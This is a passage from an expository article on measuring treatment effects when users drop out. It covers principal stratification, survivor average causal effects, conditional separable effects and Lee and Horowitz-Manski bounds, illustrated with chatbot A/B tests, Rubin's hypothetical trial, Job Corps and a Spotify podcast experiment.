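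Rosenbaum (2006), in *Comment*, partly meets both concerns by letting each patient rank death among the possible qualities of life instead of assigning it a number. In Rosenbaum's simulated trial, 16 of 325 treated patients died, compared with 111 of 325 in the control group. With death ranked below every quality of life, the median treated patient scored 4.19. Had the same patients gone untreated, the median would have been between 3.81 and 4.16, with 95% confidence. For someone who would rather die than live with a score below 3.5, the results are mixed. The treatment is still better at the median, but it is worse for patients an eighth of the way up from the bottom, who survive in a state that this person considers worse than death. Rosenbaum says the trial can't determine where death belongs in the ranking, but patients can use its results to see what follows from their own view.

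Another option is to report both results separately. Reynders, Thomassen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating treatment effects on longitudinal outcomes with attrition due to death*, recommend giving the chance of survival first, then the average quality of life among those still alive. If the two results favour different treatments, people weigh them according to the circumstances. Reynders and colleagues don't regard the difference between the two groups of survivors as bias, because the treatment causes it. Rubin calls the comparison of survivors "simply wrong", but he is answering a different question. A chatbot company could likewise publish retention beside minutes per remaining user. Together, these figures accurately forecast what a group of new users will do and let readers apply their own weights, but they don't show whether the people who stay use the chatbot more than they otherwise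 would have.

Companies can also unknowingly put a weight on leaving. Analysts often take logarithms of usage so that a few heavy users don't dominate the average, and because zero has no logarithm, they add one first. *Logs with zeros?* proves that if a treatment moves people between zero and non-zero, changing the unit of measurement can produce an effect of any size. A departure counts for more when the unit is smaller, so in the first chatbot example the average of log(1 + use) falls by 0.76 if the company measures use in minutes and by 1.96 if it measures use in seconds. The paper recommends that researchers choose the weight openly or estimate the two effects separately.

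### Where the comparison with death fails

Leaving a chatbot makes an outcome undefined, as death can in a clinical trial, only if the outcome depends on using the chatbot. ICH gives a closer parallel in a trial of treatments for diabetic foot ulcers, where a patient's leg may have to be amputated. After an amputation, the ulcer symptoms no longer exist, but researchers can still ask the patient about pain, mobility or mood.

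A subscriber who cancels in March may return in May, so the accuracy of the answers they receive is undefined in April and defined again in May. The group of always-stayers can therefore grow again, unlike the group of patients who would survive under either treatment, which can only shrink. The company also has to decide what counts as leaving. Someone who sends nothing for four weeks may have left for good or may be on holiday, and a longer cut-off would reclassify some departed users as continuing.

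People who leave often take their questions to a rival product or a search engine. The accuracy of this chatbot's answers is undefined for them, but they still have a rate of getting correct answers from any source. If a company uses that broader rate as its outcome, the missing value is unrecorded rather than undefined, and the company could in principle find it out. In the example of the slower, more accurate chatbot, the result depended on whether leavers scored above or below 62. If everyone who leaves goes to a rival that answers 65% of their questions correctly, the new version raises overall success from 69% to 70%. If the rival answers only half correctly, the new version lowers overall success from 66% to 62.5%. The company no longer has to make up a score for leavers, because the score depends on how well the alternatives work. It would still have to decide whether the gains of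 those who stayed justify the losses of those it drove away.

Most people would rank death below nearly any quality of life, so Korn has some justification for giving it the lowest score. Leaving a chatbot has no such default rank, because some people benefit from leaving.

Much of the difficulty arises because companies usually measure users of an online product through the product itself. ICH separates stopping a treatment from withdrawing from a study, and a patient who stops taking a drug can still attend the clinic. When someone stops using a chatbot, the company normally stops measuring them the same day, even though it could still survey many of these people. ICH also advises researchers to record why data are missing, because a patient recorded as "loss to follow-up" may have given up on a drug that wasn't working. A company that knows only that an account is inactive can't tell whether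 the user gave up or got what they came for.

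## The effect on people who would stay under either version

The average per remaining user misleads because each arm of a test keeps a different mix of people. One remedy is to compare outcomes for a group that is the same in both arms. In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin described a general way to define such groups, called *principal stratification*. It sorts people by what they would do under each version, rather than by what they did under the one they got.

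Each person has two potential values for staying, S(1) under the new version and S(0) under the old one, which together place them in one of the four groups from the chatbot example.

| S(1) | S(0) | Group | In the new arm | In the old arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Always-stayers | stay | stay |
| 0 | 1 | Driven-away users | leave | stay |
| 1 | 0 | Won-over users | stay | leave |
| 0 | 0 | Never-stayers | leave | leave |

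The version a person gets determines which half of the pair the company sees, but it doesn't change the pair. A driven-away user who gets the old version stays and looks like any other customer, but still belongs to the driven-away group. The pair therefore behaves like a trait the person had before the experiment, such as age, as Ding and Lu (2016) explain in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*. Being a remaining user isn't such a trait, because the version can change it. Random assignment balances the pair across the two arms, so each arm contains about the same share of always-stayers, and the difference between their averages in the two arms is a causal effect.

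The company can't directly observe which group a user belongs to. The users who stay under the new version are a mix of always-stayers and won-over users, and those who stay under the old version are a mix of always-stayers and driven-away users.

### Rubin's hypothetical trial

Rubin uses an invented medical trial to show how badly such mixtures can mislead. The outcome is a quality-of-life score two years after treatment, and patients who die before then have no score.

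| Group | Share of patients | Average score if treated | Average score if untreated | Effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 | +200 |
| Survive only if treated | 40% | 600 | dead | undefined |
| Survive only if untreated | 20% | dead | 800 | undefined |
| Die either way | 20% | dead | dead | undefined |

Suppose researchers randomly treat half of a very large sample. Of the treated patients, 60% survive. A third of these survivors would have lived either way and two thirds would have died without the treatment, so their average score is ⅓ × 900 + ⅔ × 600 = 700. Of the untreated patients, 40% survive. Half of these survivors would have lived either way and half would have died if treated, so their average score is ½ × 700 + ½ × 800 = 750.

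The treatment adds 200 points for the only patients who would have a score with or without it, but researchers who compared survivors would conclude that it saves lives but lowers survivors' scores by 50 points. The earlier formula accounts for the whole gap: 200 − 50 − 200 = −50. It subtracts 50 because the untreated survivors include some fairly healthy people whom the treatment would have killed. It then subtracts 200 because the treatment kept alive many people in poor health.

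Statisticians call the +200 the *survivor average causal effect*, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = 1, S(0) = 1], which is the average effect among people who would survive under either treatment. For a product, it is the average effect on always-stayers, which was −1.8 minutes in the earlier chatbot example. Ding and Lu, following Rubin, regard it as the only sensible subgroup effect when death removes the outcome, because everyone else lacks an outcome under at least one treatment.

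### What can identify the effect

An effect is *identified* if a large enough experiment would reveal it. Random assignment identifies the average effect on all assigned users, but not the effect on always-stayers, so researchers need further assumptions.

The most common assumption is *monotonicity*, meaning that the change affects people's decision to stay in only one direction. If a new version can drive users away but can't win any over, everyone who remains under it is an always-stayer, and everyone who leaves the old version is a never-stayer. With retention of 80% under the old version and 50% under the new one, 50% of users must be always-stayers, 30% driven-away users and 20% never-stayers. The company can then observe how always-stayers fare under the new version, but not under the old one, where they are still mixed with driven-away users.

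Ding and Lu point out that data can contradict monotonicity only if retention moves in the direction the assumption rules out. In Rubin's trial, survival rises from 40% to 60%, so researchers who assumed that the treatment killed nobody would see no sign of their mistake. They would conclude that 40% of patients survive either way and average 750 if untreated, when the true figures are 20% and 700.

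*Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* considers monotonicity plausible for telecare, a service meant to improve older people's well-being. But Robins, Rotnitzky and Vansteelandt (2007), in *Discussion of "Principal stratification designs"*, doubt it even for treatments meant to save lives. Clot-dissolving drugs for stroke can cause fatal bleeding, and a patient rushed to hospital can die because the paramedics didn't stop to stabilise them. Monotonicity is even less plausible for most changes to a chatbot. Longer answers, a warmer tone or more frequent refusals will each please some people and annoy others. It is more plausible for a price rise with no other change, since few people would stay because the price went up.

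Economists often pair monotonicity with an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that the treatment can't affect the outcome of anyone whose status it doesn't change. Rubin explains that this assumption is no use here because it sets the effect on people who would survive either way to zero, which is the effect the researchers want to estimate.

Researchers can also record traits before the change that predict both who will stay and what their outcomes will be. Rubin adds one to the invented trial, a quality-of-life score from before treatment. It averages about 800 for patients who survive either way, 500 for those who survive only if treated, 900 for those who survive only if untreated and 300 for those who die either way. If scores vary little within each group, researchers can compare treated and untreated patients who started near 800 and recover the true effect of +200. In the real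 ALS trial, patients' initial lung capacity and its rate of decline strongly predicted both survival and later lung capacity. Measurements taken after treatment began don't help in the same way, since the treatment may have changed them.

An AI company has years of history for some users and almost none for people who signed up last week. Past behaviour also shows how people respond to versions they have already used, so it may be a poor guide to who will leave when the company adds something unfamiliar.

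### Weighting people by their chance of staying

Recorded traits rarely separate the groups as clearly as in Rubin's example. Ding and Lu therefore use *principal scores*, the probabilities that a person with given traits belongs to each group. To estimate the effect from these scores, they must assume *principal ignorability*, which means that people with the same recorded traits have the same distribution of outcomes under a given version, whichever group they belong to.

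Suppose a new version may drive some users away but won't keep anyone who would have left under the old one. The company wants to know how it affects satisfaction, which users rate out of 10. Out of every 100 people who get the old version, 40 programmers and 40 people looking for quick facts remain. The programmers rate it 8 and the fact-seekers 6, for an average of 7. Under the new version, 40 programmers and 10 fact-seekers remain, and their average rating is 7.4, so satisfaction seems to have risen by 0.4.

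But only a quarter of the fact-seekers who stay with the old version would also stay with the new one, so the company weights each of these fact-seekers by a quarter and each programmer by one. The weighted average under the old version is (40 × 8 + 10 × 6) / 50 = 7.6, so the estimated effect on always-stayers is −0.2.

The calculation assumes that the 10 fact-seekers who would stay under either version like the old one as much as the 30 who would leave do. If those 10 were enthusiasts who rated the old version 8, the true effect would be −0.6. If they rated it 4 and stayed only because their employer paid for it, the effect would be +0.2, though the company would have the same data in both cases.

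Feller, Mealli and Miratrix (2016), in *Principal Score Methods*, call versions of principal ignorability quite strong in practice. The assumption requires researchers to have recorded every trait that predicts both group membership and the outcome. Sales, Vanacore and Ottmar (2022), in *GEEPERs*, observe that randomised trials exist to avoid assumptions like this. An AI company is unlikely to know how patient its users are, whether they also pay for a rival product or how much is at stake in the answers they get. All three could affect whether people stay and how satisfied they are.

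If a change repels some users and attracts others, monotonicity fails and the company can't calculate the size of each group from retention. The company would also need principal ignorability to hold under both versions, because always-stayers would be mixed with other people in both arms. Ding and Lu say that researchers should always test how much their results change when these assumptions are wrong.

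### Assuming the shape of the outcomes

Researchers can also try to separate the groups by assuming a shape for the distribution of each group's outcomes. Suppose the scores within every group in Rubin's trial follow a bell curve. Treated survivors then form two clusters, a third around 900 and two thirds around 600. Untreated survivors form two overlapping clusters of equal size, around 700 and 800.

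Patients who would survive either way must form one cluster in each arm, and that cluster must be the same share of all patients in both arms. Each untreated cluster is half of the 40% who survive, or 20% of patients. The only treated cluster of that size is the one around 900, which is a third of the 60% who survive. Patients who would survive either way must therefore average 900 if treated. The two untreated clusters are the same size, so the data aren't enough to tell which one is theirs, and the effect of treatment on them is either +200 or +100.

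Rubin warns that such estimates become more fragile as the groups get closer in size or in average score. They are also risky when usage doesn't follow a bell curve. If a product has many light users and a few very heavy ones, a single group can look like two. Sales and colleagues add that these models are hard to test and can give badly biased estimates even when the assumed shape is right. Their regression method doesn't assume bell curves or principal ignorability, but it does make a different independence assumption. It also works only when everyone's group can be observed in one arm, as in a test of a hint button that exists only in the new version of a tutoring program.

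### A field experiment at Spotify

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, applied principal stratification to a test of podcast recommendations on Spotify. It included 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify before the test. For two weeks in spring 2019, they saw a row of suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own gender, age group and country. The treatment group saw ten that a neural network chose for each person based on their music listening and demographics.

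The personalised suggestions raised podcast streams per user by 28.90% and the number of people who streamed at least one podcast by 36.33%. Because the number of listeners rose by a larger percentage than streams, streams per listener fell by about 5%. A team that tracked only streams per listener would have thought personalisation had failed.

In this test, S = 1 means that a person streamed at least one podcast. Always-stayers correspond to people who would stream under either set of suggestions, and won-over users to people who would stream only with the personalised ones. Holtz and colleagues assumed that nobody would stream only with the popular suggestions. They used age group, gender and account age to predict each person's chance of belonging to each group, and used those chances as weights.

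The personalised suggestions led won-over listeners, who would otherwise have streamed nothing, to stream an estimated 1.505 more podcasts each. People who would have listened anyway streamed an estimated 0.082 fewer (95% confidence interval 0.055 to 0.112 fewer). On these estimates, the whole increase came from the won-over listeners.

The researchers also measured how varied each person's listening was across podcast categories, and the result depended on whom they counted. Across all users, variety rose by 21.16%, because people who streamed nothing scored zero and the treatment reduced their number. Among listeners, it fell by 11.51%, which Holtz and colleagues acknowledge isn't a causal effect. (One of their tables gives this difference a positive sign, but the table's figures imply a fall.) Among people who would have listened anyway, they estimated a fall of 0.070 on the variety index.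 This last estimate is the most informative, because someone who streams nothing has no mix of podcasts to measure.

To check the weights, Holtz and colleagues tested whether the treatment seemed to affect age, gender or account age within each estimated group. The treatment can't change these traits, so an apparent effect would have suggested a problem with the weights. The differences were close to zero, which is reassuring about those three traits but not about others, such as how much a person enjoys listening to people talk. Monotonicity is also doubtful, since some users might try a famous show from the popular list but ignore ten unfamiliar ones.

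The published percentages show how much the result for existing listeners depends on principal ignorability. Under monotonicity, there were 36.33% as many won-over listeners as people who would have listened anyway. If the treatment had no effect on the people who would have listened anyway, the won-over listeners would account for the entire 28.90% increase and must have streamed, on average, about 80% as much as listeners in the control group. If they streamed less than that, the people who would have listened anyway must have streamed more because of the treatment. People who try podcasts only after a personal recommendation may well be less keen, so the estimated fall of 0.082 is uncertain. The finding that most of the increase came from won-over listeners is more robust, because it holds as long as they streamed at least 40% as much as listeners in the control group.

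The arms may also have differed slightly from the start. Spotify assigned users in large batches, and the treatment batches had about 1% fewer eligible users on average. Holtz and colleagues attribute this to random errors in generating the personalised suggestions. If those errors were more common for some kinds of user, the treatment arm would have been missing some of those users before anyone chose a podcast.

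### Criticism and replies

James Robins introduced the effect on people who would survive either way in 1986, and has since been one of its main critics. In *Conditional separable effects*, Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020) object that nobody can observe who these people are, that they may be a small and very unusual group, and that there may be none. After a drastic redesign of a chatbot, for example, the people who would stay under either version might mostly be those with no alternative.

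Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, go further and question whether the groups exist. A person belongs to one of the four groups only if it is settled in advance whether they would stay under each version. Dawid and Didelez think that people are rarely so predictable. Someone may leave a chatbot because it failed on the afternoon of a deadline, and might have stayed if the deadline had been a day later. Such a person has only a probability of staying under each version, so they don't belong to any of the groups.

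They also doubt that the effect helps anyone choose a treatment, since doctors can't tell at the time who would survive either way. They prefer an approach suggested by the statisticians Sjölander and Joffe, which compares the consequences of the available decisions. A company about to launch a new version for everybody is in the same position as the doctor, because it can't give the new version only to always-stayers and has to accept the loss of the users it drives away.

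Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, objects more narrowly to replacing a question about everyone, or about how a treatment works, with one about a subgroup because the framework can express only that. He accepts that the effect on people who would survive regardless of treatment is sometimes exactly what researchers want to know.

Robins, Rotnitzky and Vansteelandt raise a further problem about what the group has in common. They imagine a study of whether anxious, controlling people are more likely than relaxed people to die in hospital after a car accident. The study covers only people who would have an accident with either temperament. Anxious people are vigilant and avoid most minor accidents, so the accidents they do have tend to be serious. They would therefore die more often even if their temperament did them no harm in hospital. Researchers could include only people whose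 accident would be equally serious with either temperament, but hardly anyone would qualify.

That criticism concerns using these groups to trace causal pathways, but AI products have a similar problem because few users would have the same conversations under both versions. An always-stayer might use a chatbot every day under one version and once a month under the other, and might ask harder questions under one of them. The share of successful conversations would then differ even if both versions answered any given question equally well.

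Defenders reply that the effect can still be useful to know. In a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Devan Mehrotra described an HIV vaccine trial that used this approach for its main analysis. Its developers thought the vaccine was less likely to prevent infection, so they also needed to know whether it reduced the amount of virus in people who would become infected with or without it. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows who those people are, or who they would be in the next population, because behaviour often changes once a trial's results come out. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal stratification"*, also defend some such effects in vaccine research as scientifically interesting.

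Digital products raise similar questions. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, a paper on therapy delivered over the internet, gives the example of asking which of two programmes has longer-lasting effects among people who would complete both. It adds that researchers can't observe who these people are, and that even defining completion can be hard.

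Knowing about the groups can also help individuals, even if nobody can say exactly who belongs to which. In Rubin's trial, a patient in better health than most might resemble the people who would survive either way, or the people the treatment would kill. Rubin suggests that such a patient would particularly want to learn why the treatment kills some people, and could then make a more informed choice. The effect on always-stayers is most useful to the company as a diagnosis, because it can show that a product is getting worse for its most committed users while the average per remaining user rises. The decision to launch also depends on how many people the change drives away and what happens to them.

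### Conditional separable effects

Stensrud and colleagues propose an alternative, the *conditional separable effect*, which concerns people researchers can observe. They split a treatment into two components, one that may affect survival and one that may affect the outcome in other ways. Researchers could in principle make each component separately and test all four combinations.

Suppose a new version of a chatbot has a stricter limit on daily messages, which drives people away, and a better method of checking its sources, which makes answers more accurate. The company builds four versions, one for each combination of old or new limit and old or new checking. It then compares accuracy among the users who remain in the two versions with the new limit.

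This comparison is fair if the method of checking has no effect on who stays, a requirement that Stensrud and colleagues call an *isolation* condition. The same people would then stay with either method, and the company can see who they are. If c is the method of checking and m is the message limit, the effect is E[Y(c = 1, m) − Y(c = 0, m) | S(m) = 1], where S depends only on the limit.

The four-version test can also show that the condition is false. If retention differs between two versions with the same limit, the checking must be affecting who stays. Equal retention doesn't prove the condition, since the checking could drive away some users and persuade as many others to stay. Still, being able to refute the condition is an advantage over the always-stayer effect, which usually rests on assumptions that no experiment could refute. The method also suits software companies, which can build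 four versions of a product far more easily than a drug company can make four drugs.

Stensrud and colleagues applied it to a trial of 487 men with advanced prostate cancer, who received either docetaxel with estramustine or mitoxantrone with prednisone. After a year, 79% of the docetaxel group and 72% of the mitoxantrone group were alive. Quality of life had fallen by an average of 4.4 points among survivors in the docetaxel group and 9.1 points among survivors in the mitoxantrone group, but the two averages were taken over different sets of survivors.

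The researchers treated docetaxel and mitoxantrone as the components that affect survival, and estramustine and prednisone as the components that affect only quality of life. They estimated that if patients had taken docetaxel with prednisone, a combination that nobody in the trial received, quality of life would have fallen by 5.5 to 6.1 points, depending on the method. That is slightly worse than the 4.4-point fall with estramustine instead of prednisone, but the estimates were too uncertain to show a real difference. Only 152 of the 368 survivors had a quality-of-life measurement, and the estimates assume that the researchers had accounted for every shared cause of survival and quality of life.

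The conditional separable effect equals the effect on people who would survive either way only if further conditions hold. It is enough that monotonicity holds and that the survival component affects the outcome only through survival, which is a second isolation condition. Stensrud and colleagues didn't believe monotonicity held in the cancer trial, because tumours differ and each drug might save patients the other would not.

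Isolation will often fail for AI products, because the things that make a chatbot better also tend to keep people using it. Stensrud and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. If a drug component changes a patient's quality of life in the first months, and that affects survival, the component isn't isolated unless one of those effects takes longer than the study. Similarly, more accurate answers in the first week could persuade someone to stay for a second week. Isolation is more plausible for changes that users rarely notice, such as the accuracy of references that few people check. Stensrud and colleagues argue that if nobody can describe a believable way to separate the two components, it is unclear what practical use there is in any effect on the outcome apart from survival, including the effect on people who would survive either way.

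## Bounding the effect when the groups cannot be identified

To estimate the effect on always-stayers as a single number, a company has to assume something about how they differ from the users mixed in with them. Without such an assumption, it can still calculate the largest and smallest effects that fit its data, which statisticians call *bounds*. The economist David Lee devised a widely used method for doing this. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) applies it to a job-training programme, but it suits any randomised experiment with missing outcomes.

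### Trimming the fuller arm

Lee's method needs random assignment and monotonicity, which holds if a new version can only drive users away. In that case, the only unknown average is the always-stayers' average under the old version, because the users who stay with that version also include those the new one would drive away. The company can't tell the two groups apart, but it knows how many people are in each, which limits the possible values of the always-stayers' average.

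1. Calculate the share of assigned users who remain in each arm.
2. Subtract the smaller share from the larger and divide by the larger. The result is the excess share, the fraction of remaining users in the fuller arm who would have left in the other.
3. In the fuller arm, remove that fraction of remaining users from the top of the ranking by outcome. Average the rest and compare with the other arm's average.
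4. Put those users back, remove the same fraction from the bottom instead, and compare again.

The two comparisons bound the effect because the average for always-stayers cannot be higher than that of an equally large group of the highest-ranked users, or lower than that of the lowest-ranked.

In the earlier chatbot example, the old version keeps 80 of 100 users and the new one keeps 50. The excess share is 30/80 = 0.375, so the company removes 30 of the old version's 80 remaining users. Without the 30 lightest users, the old version's average is 30 minutes a day, and the new version's average of 28.2 is 1.8 lower. Without the 30 heaviest, the old version's average is 10, and the new version's is 18.2 higher. The effect on always-stayers therefore lies between −1.8 and +18.2 minutes. The metric rose by 5.7 minutes, but the data are also consistent with a fall for always-stayers, so the rise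 doesn't show that anyone gained. The true effect is −1.8, the bottom of the interval, because the users who left were among the lightest.

Lee proved that these bounds are *sharp*, meaning that no analysis of the same data can narrow them without a further assumption. For every value between them, there is a possible population of users that has that effect and would produce exactly the data the company sees.

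The interval tends to be lopsided for usage data. If the heaviest 5% of users account for half of all minutes, removing them lowers the average by 47%, while removing the lightest 5% raises it by about 5% at most. A company whose new version drives people away therefore often cannot rule out a large gain among those who stay.

### The Job Corps study

Job Corps is a US government programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Most participants live at a centre for several months and receive about 1,100 hours of teaching and vocational training. In the mid-1990s, the Department of Labor randomly chose some eligible applicants for a control group and barred them from the programme for three years. It followed the control group and a group of applicants who could enrol for four years. By the fourth year, the programme had raised earnings by about 12%. Lee wanted to know whether participants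 had become more skilled and earned more per hour, or had only worked more.

Random assignment couldn't settle this, because only people with jobs have an hourly wage and the programme affected who had a job. It lowered employment in roughly the first two years, when many participants were in training, and raised it afterwards.

At week 90, about 54% of people had no wage, yet Lee's bounds put the effect on the wages of people who would have worked either way between 4.2% and 4.3%. The interval is narrow because employment was almost equal in the two groups, which left almost nothing to trim. Its width depends on the difference between the groups in how many people are missing, so it can be narrow even when many people are missing. It covers only the uncertainty about who is missing. When Lee also allowed for chance, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4% to 9.2%.

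After four years, about 61% of the treatment group and 57% of the control group were employed. Lee trimmed 6.8% of the employed treatment group and obtained bounds of −1.9% and 9.3% on the wage effect, so wages could have fallen slightly or risen. Lee nevertheless argues that the training worked. Participants had spent time in classes that they could have spent gaining work experience, and if they had learned nothing useful, their wages should have been about 5.8% lower. The bounds exclude a fall that large. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment didn't measure the 5.8%, which comes from Lee's assumptions about how quickly young workers' wages grow.

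### Assuming the worst about everyone missing

The econometricians Horowitz and Manski proposed bounds that don't need monotonicity. The researcher gives every missing person in one arm the highest possible outcome and every missing person in the other arm the lowest, then does the reverse. The two resulting estimates are the bounds, and the distance between them is the range of possible outcomes multiplied by the sum of the two arms' missing shares.

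For Job Corps after four years, Lee found that these bounds ran from −0.75 to +0.80 in the logarithm of wages, so the programme could have cut wages by more than half or more than doubled them. This interval is about 14 times as wide as the one from Lee's own method, mainly because around 40% of people had no job and the wider interval allows for all of them having extreme wages.

The two methods also estimate different effects. Horowitz and Manski's bounds cover the effect on everyone, so they assume that a jobless person has a wage nobody recorded, such as the wage an employer would have offered. Lee's bounds cover only people who would have a wage with or without the treatment. For an AI product, Horowitz and Manski's worst-case method therefore suits unrecorded outcomes, such as the opinions of users who ignored a survey, better than undefined ones. It can be informative if nearly everyone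 answers. On a yes-or-no question, a 90% response rate in both arms gives an interval 20 percentage points wide, while a 10% rate gives one 180 points wide, out of a possible 200.

### Narrowing the interval

Researchers can often narrow Lee's bounds by grouping people according to traits recorded before the experiment, trimming within each group and averaging the results. Suppose the company in the chatbot example groups users by how much they used the chatbot before the test. All 20 heavy users stay under both versions, so none are trimmed, and their use falls by 3 minutes. Of the 60 casual users who stay under the old version, half would leave under the new one. All 60 use the chatbot for 10 minutes, so the average is 10 whichever half the company removes, and the effect on casual always-stayers is −1. The weighted average is (20 × −3 + 30 × −1) / 50 = −1.8. Both bounds equal the true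 effect, which is a decrease rather than the apparent gain.

Real users differ more within each group. In the earlier variation, casual always-stayers went from 13 minutes to 12, and casual users who were driven away had used the old version for 7 minutes. The same calculation then gives bounds of −1.8 and +1.8. This interval is much narrower than the one without grouping, which runs from −1.8 to +20.6, but the company still couldn't tell whether use had risen or fallen. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that when outcomes vary equally within every group, the width of the interval is proportional to the variation that recorded traits don't explain. Grouping made less difference to the four-year Job Corps result, where Lee divided people into five groups by predicted wage and the interval became only 11% narrower.

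A company can also assume *stochastic dominance*, which Imai (2008) considers in *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*. Here it would mean that, for any number of minutes, the share of always-stayers who would exceed it under the old version is at least as large as the share of driven-away users who would. This rules out the possibility that the heaviest users left. The always-stayers must then have averaged at least 22.5 minutes under the old version, so the effect on them is at most 28.2 − 22.5 = +5.7 minutes. The company's headline rise is therefore the upper bound, and the interval is −1.8 to +5.7 minutes.

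The Reddit data described earlier, in which people who left had posted less from the start, support that assumption for ordinary departures. But it would fail under a strict new message limit, which would mostly drive away heavy users. It also fails in Rubin's hypothetical trial, where untreated patients who would survive either way score 700 and those whom the treatment would kill score 800. *Bounds on Average and Quantile Treatment Effects of Job Corps Training* (Blanco, Flores and Flores-Lagunes, 2011) uses a milder assumption about the groups' average wages. For the demographic groups with statistically significant effects, its bounds on the wage effect lay between 4.6% and 12%.

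Asking about the median instead of the average can help as much as adding an assumption. Imai also derives sharp bounds for medians, which extreme users affect less. In the chatbot example, the always-stayers' median use is 10 minutes a day with the old version, whichever 30 people the company removes, and 9 minutes with the new one. Monotonicity alone therefore shows that the median fell by a minute, although it can't show whether the average rose or fell.

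### Trimming in experiments with AI and online platforms

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, used Lee bounds in an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Some pairs had to follow a structured procedure for writing a plan with Copilot, and others worked as they liked. Pairs in the structured group produced far fewer documents, and quality could be graded only where a document existed. Farach and colleagues therefore calculated bounds on the effect on quality, and also analysed failure to produce a document as a separate outcome.

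In that experiment, the control group worked in the morning and the treatment group in the afternoon, so time of day could account for some of the difference. Trimming can't correct for this, because Lee's bounds allow for people who go missing after assignment but assume that the treatment is the only systematic difference between the groups.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. In the first, 89.8% of believers in the debunking group gave a final answer, compared with 97.7% of those in the comparison group, who discussed something irrelevant with the chatbot. The researchers trimmed 8.1% of the comparison group. In the second experiment, the debunking group had the higher response rate, 97.2% against 96.5%, so they trimmed 0.7% of that group.

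Bounds based on such a small share will usually be close together, but the switch shows how much the method assumes. The first calculation assumes that debunking never keeps anyone who would have left the irrelevant conversation, and the second assumes that it never drives anyone away. An argument with a chatbot could easily keep some people and drive others away. When response rates are this close, chance can also determine which arm researchers trim, and Lee recommends reporting the untrimmed comparison as well.

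*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on a social media platform, records outcomes as zero for users who leave and reports Lee bounds as a check. Zero is correct for the number of toxic posts a departed user sees on the platform. The paper also uses zero for the proportion of posts seen that are toxic, which is undefined for someone who sees no posts, so the check matters more for the proportion. The author found that the bounds were tight.

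### What happens when monotonicity is false

Sharp bounds can exclude the truth if the assumptions behind them are wrong. In Rubin's trial, 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients survive. A researcher who assumed that the treatment killed nobody would calculate an excess share of (60 − 40)/60, or one third, and trim that share of the treated survivors. For simplicity, suppose that every patient scores their group's average, so a third of treated survivors score 900 and two thirds score 600.

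Removing the top third leaves an average of 600, which is 150 below the untreated survivors' average of 750. Removing the bottom third leaves an average of 750, so the difference is zero. The researcher would conclude that the effect on people who survive either way was between −150 and 0, when it is really +200.

Monotonicity can also fail when both arms keep equal numbers of people. Suppose each arm of a chatbot experiment has 100 users, of whom 50 are programmers who use it for 40 minutes a day and 50 look up quick facts for 10 minutes a day. The old version keeps 30 programmers and all 50 fact-seekers, while the new version keeps all 50 programmers and 30 fact-seekers. Retention is 80% in both arms, so Lee's method trims nothing, and its lower and upper bounds both equal 28.75 − 21.25 = 7.5 minutes. These bounds are wrong because the people who would stay under both versions use the chatbot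 equally under either, so the true effect on them is zero.

Lee describes a partial check for cases like this. If both arms keep equal shares of people and monotonicity holds, the people who remain should have similar traits in each arm. In the chatbot case they clearly don't. In Job Corps at week 90, Lee found no significant differences between employed people in the two groups. The check can't detect differences in traits that nobody recorded.

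Zhang and Rubin derived bounds that don't require monotonicity, and Imai proved that they are sharp. The bounds depend on the smallest possible share of always-stayers. In the first chatbot example, 80 of every 100 users stay under the old version, and at most 50 of those 80 would leave under the new one, so at least 30 must be always-stayers. Without monotonicity, they could be any 30 of the 80 who stay under the old version and any 30 of the 50 who stay under the new one.

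| Which 30 users are the always-stayers | Average, old version | Average, new version |
|---|---|---|
| The heaviest in the arm | 43.3 | 41.0 |
| The lightest in the arm | 10.0 | 9.0 |

The bounds are therefore 9.0 − 43.3 = −34.3 and 41.0 − 10.0 = +31.0, an interval more than three times as wide as the one with monotonicity. A company may be willing to make a weaker assumption than monotonicity, for instance that the new version keeps at most 5 users in 100 who would have left under the old one. At least 45 users are then always-stayers, and the same calculation gives bounds of −7.2 and +20.3.

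The smallest possible share of always-stayers is the sum of the two retention rates minus 100%. If the rates add up to 100% or less, there may be hardly any always-stayers, and the method becomes useless. Rubin's trial is exactly at this limit, with survival rates of 60% and 40%. The few patients who survive either way could be those with the lowest treated scores and the highest untreated ones, or the reverse, so the bounds are 600 − 800 = −200 and 900 − 700 = +200. This interval contains the true effect but reflects only the range of survivors' scores. Paid AI products would often be below the limit in a long experiment. Egan and colleagues found annual retention of 20% to 45% in card data, and two arms with rates in that range would add up to at most 90% after a year.

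### Letting the direction differ between groups

Semenova's method works even when a change drives some kinds of people away and keeps others. It requires only *conditional monotonicity*, which means that the change affects retention in the same direction for everyone with the same recorded traits. The researcher trims the old arm for groups whose retention falls and the new arm for groups whose retention rises. The overall bounds are an average across groups, weighted by how many people in each would stay under either version.

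This gives the correct answer in the case of the programmers and fact-seekers. The company trims 20 of the 50 programmers in the new arm and 20 of the 50 fact-seekers in the old arm. In both arms, programmers average 40 minutes and fact-seekers average 10, so the estimated effect is zero.

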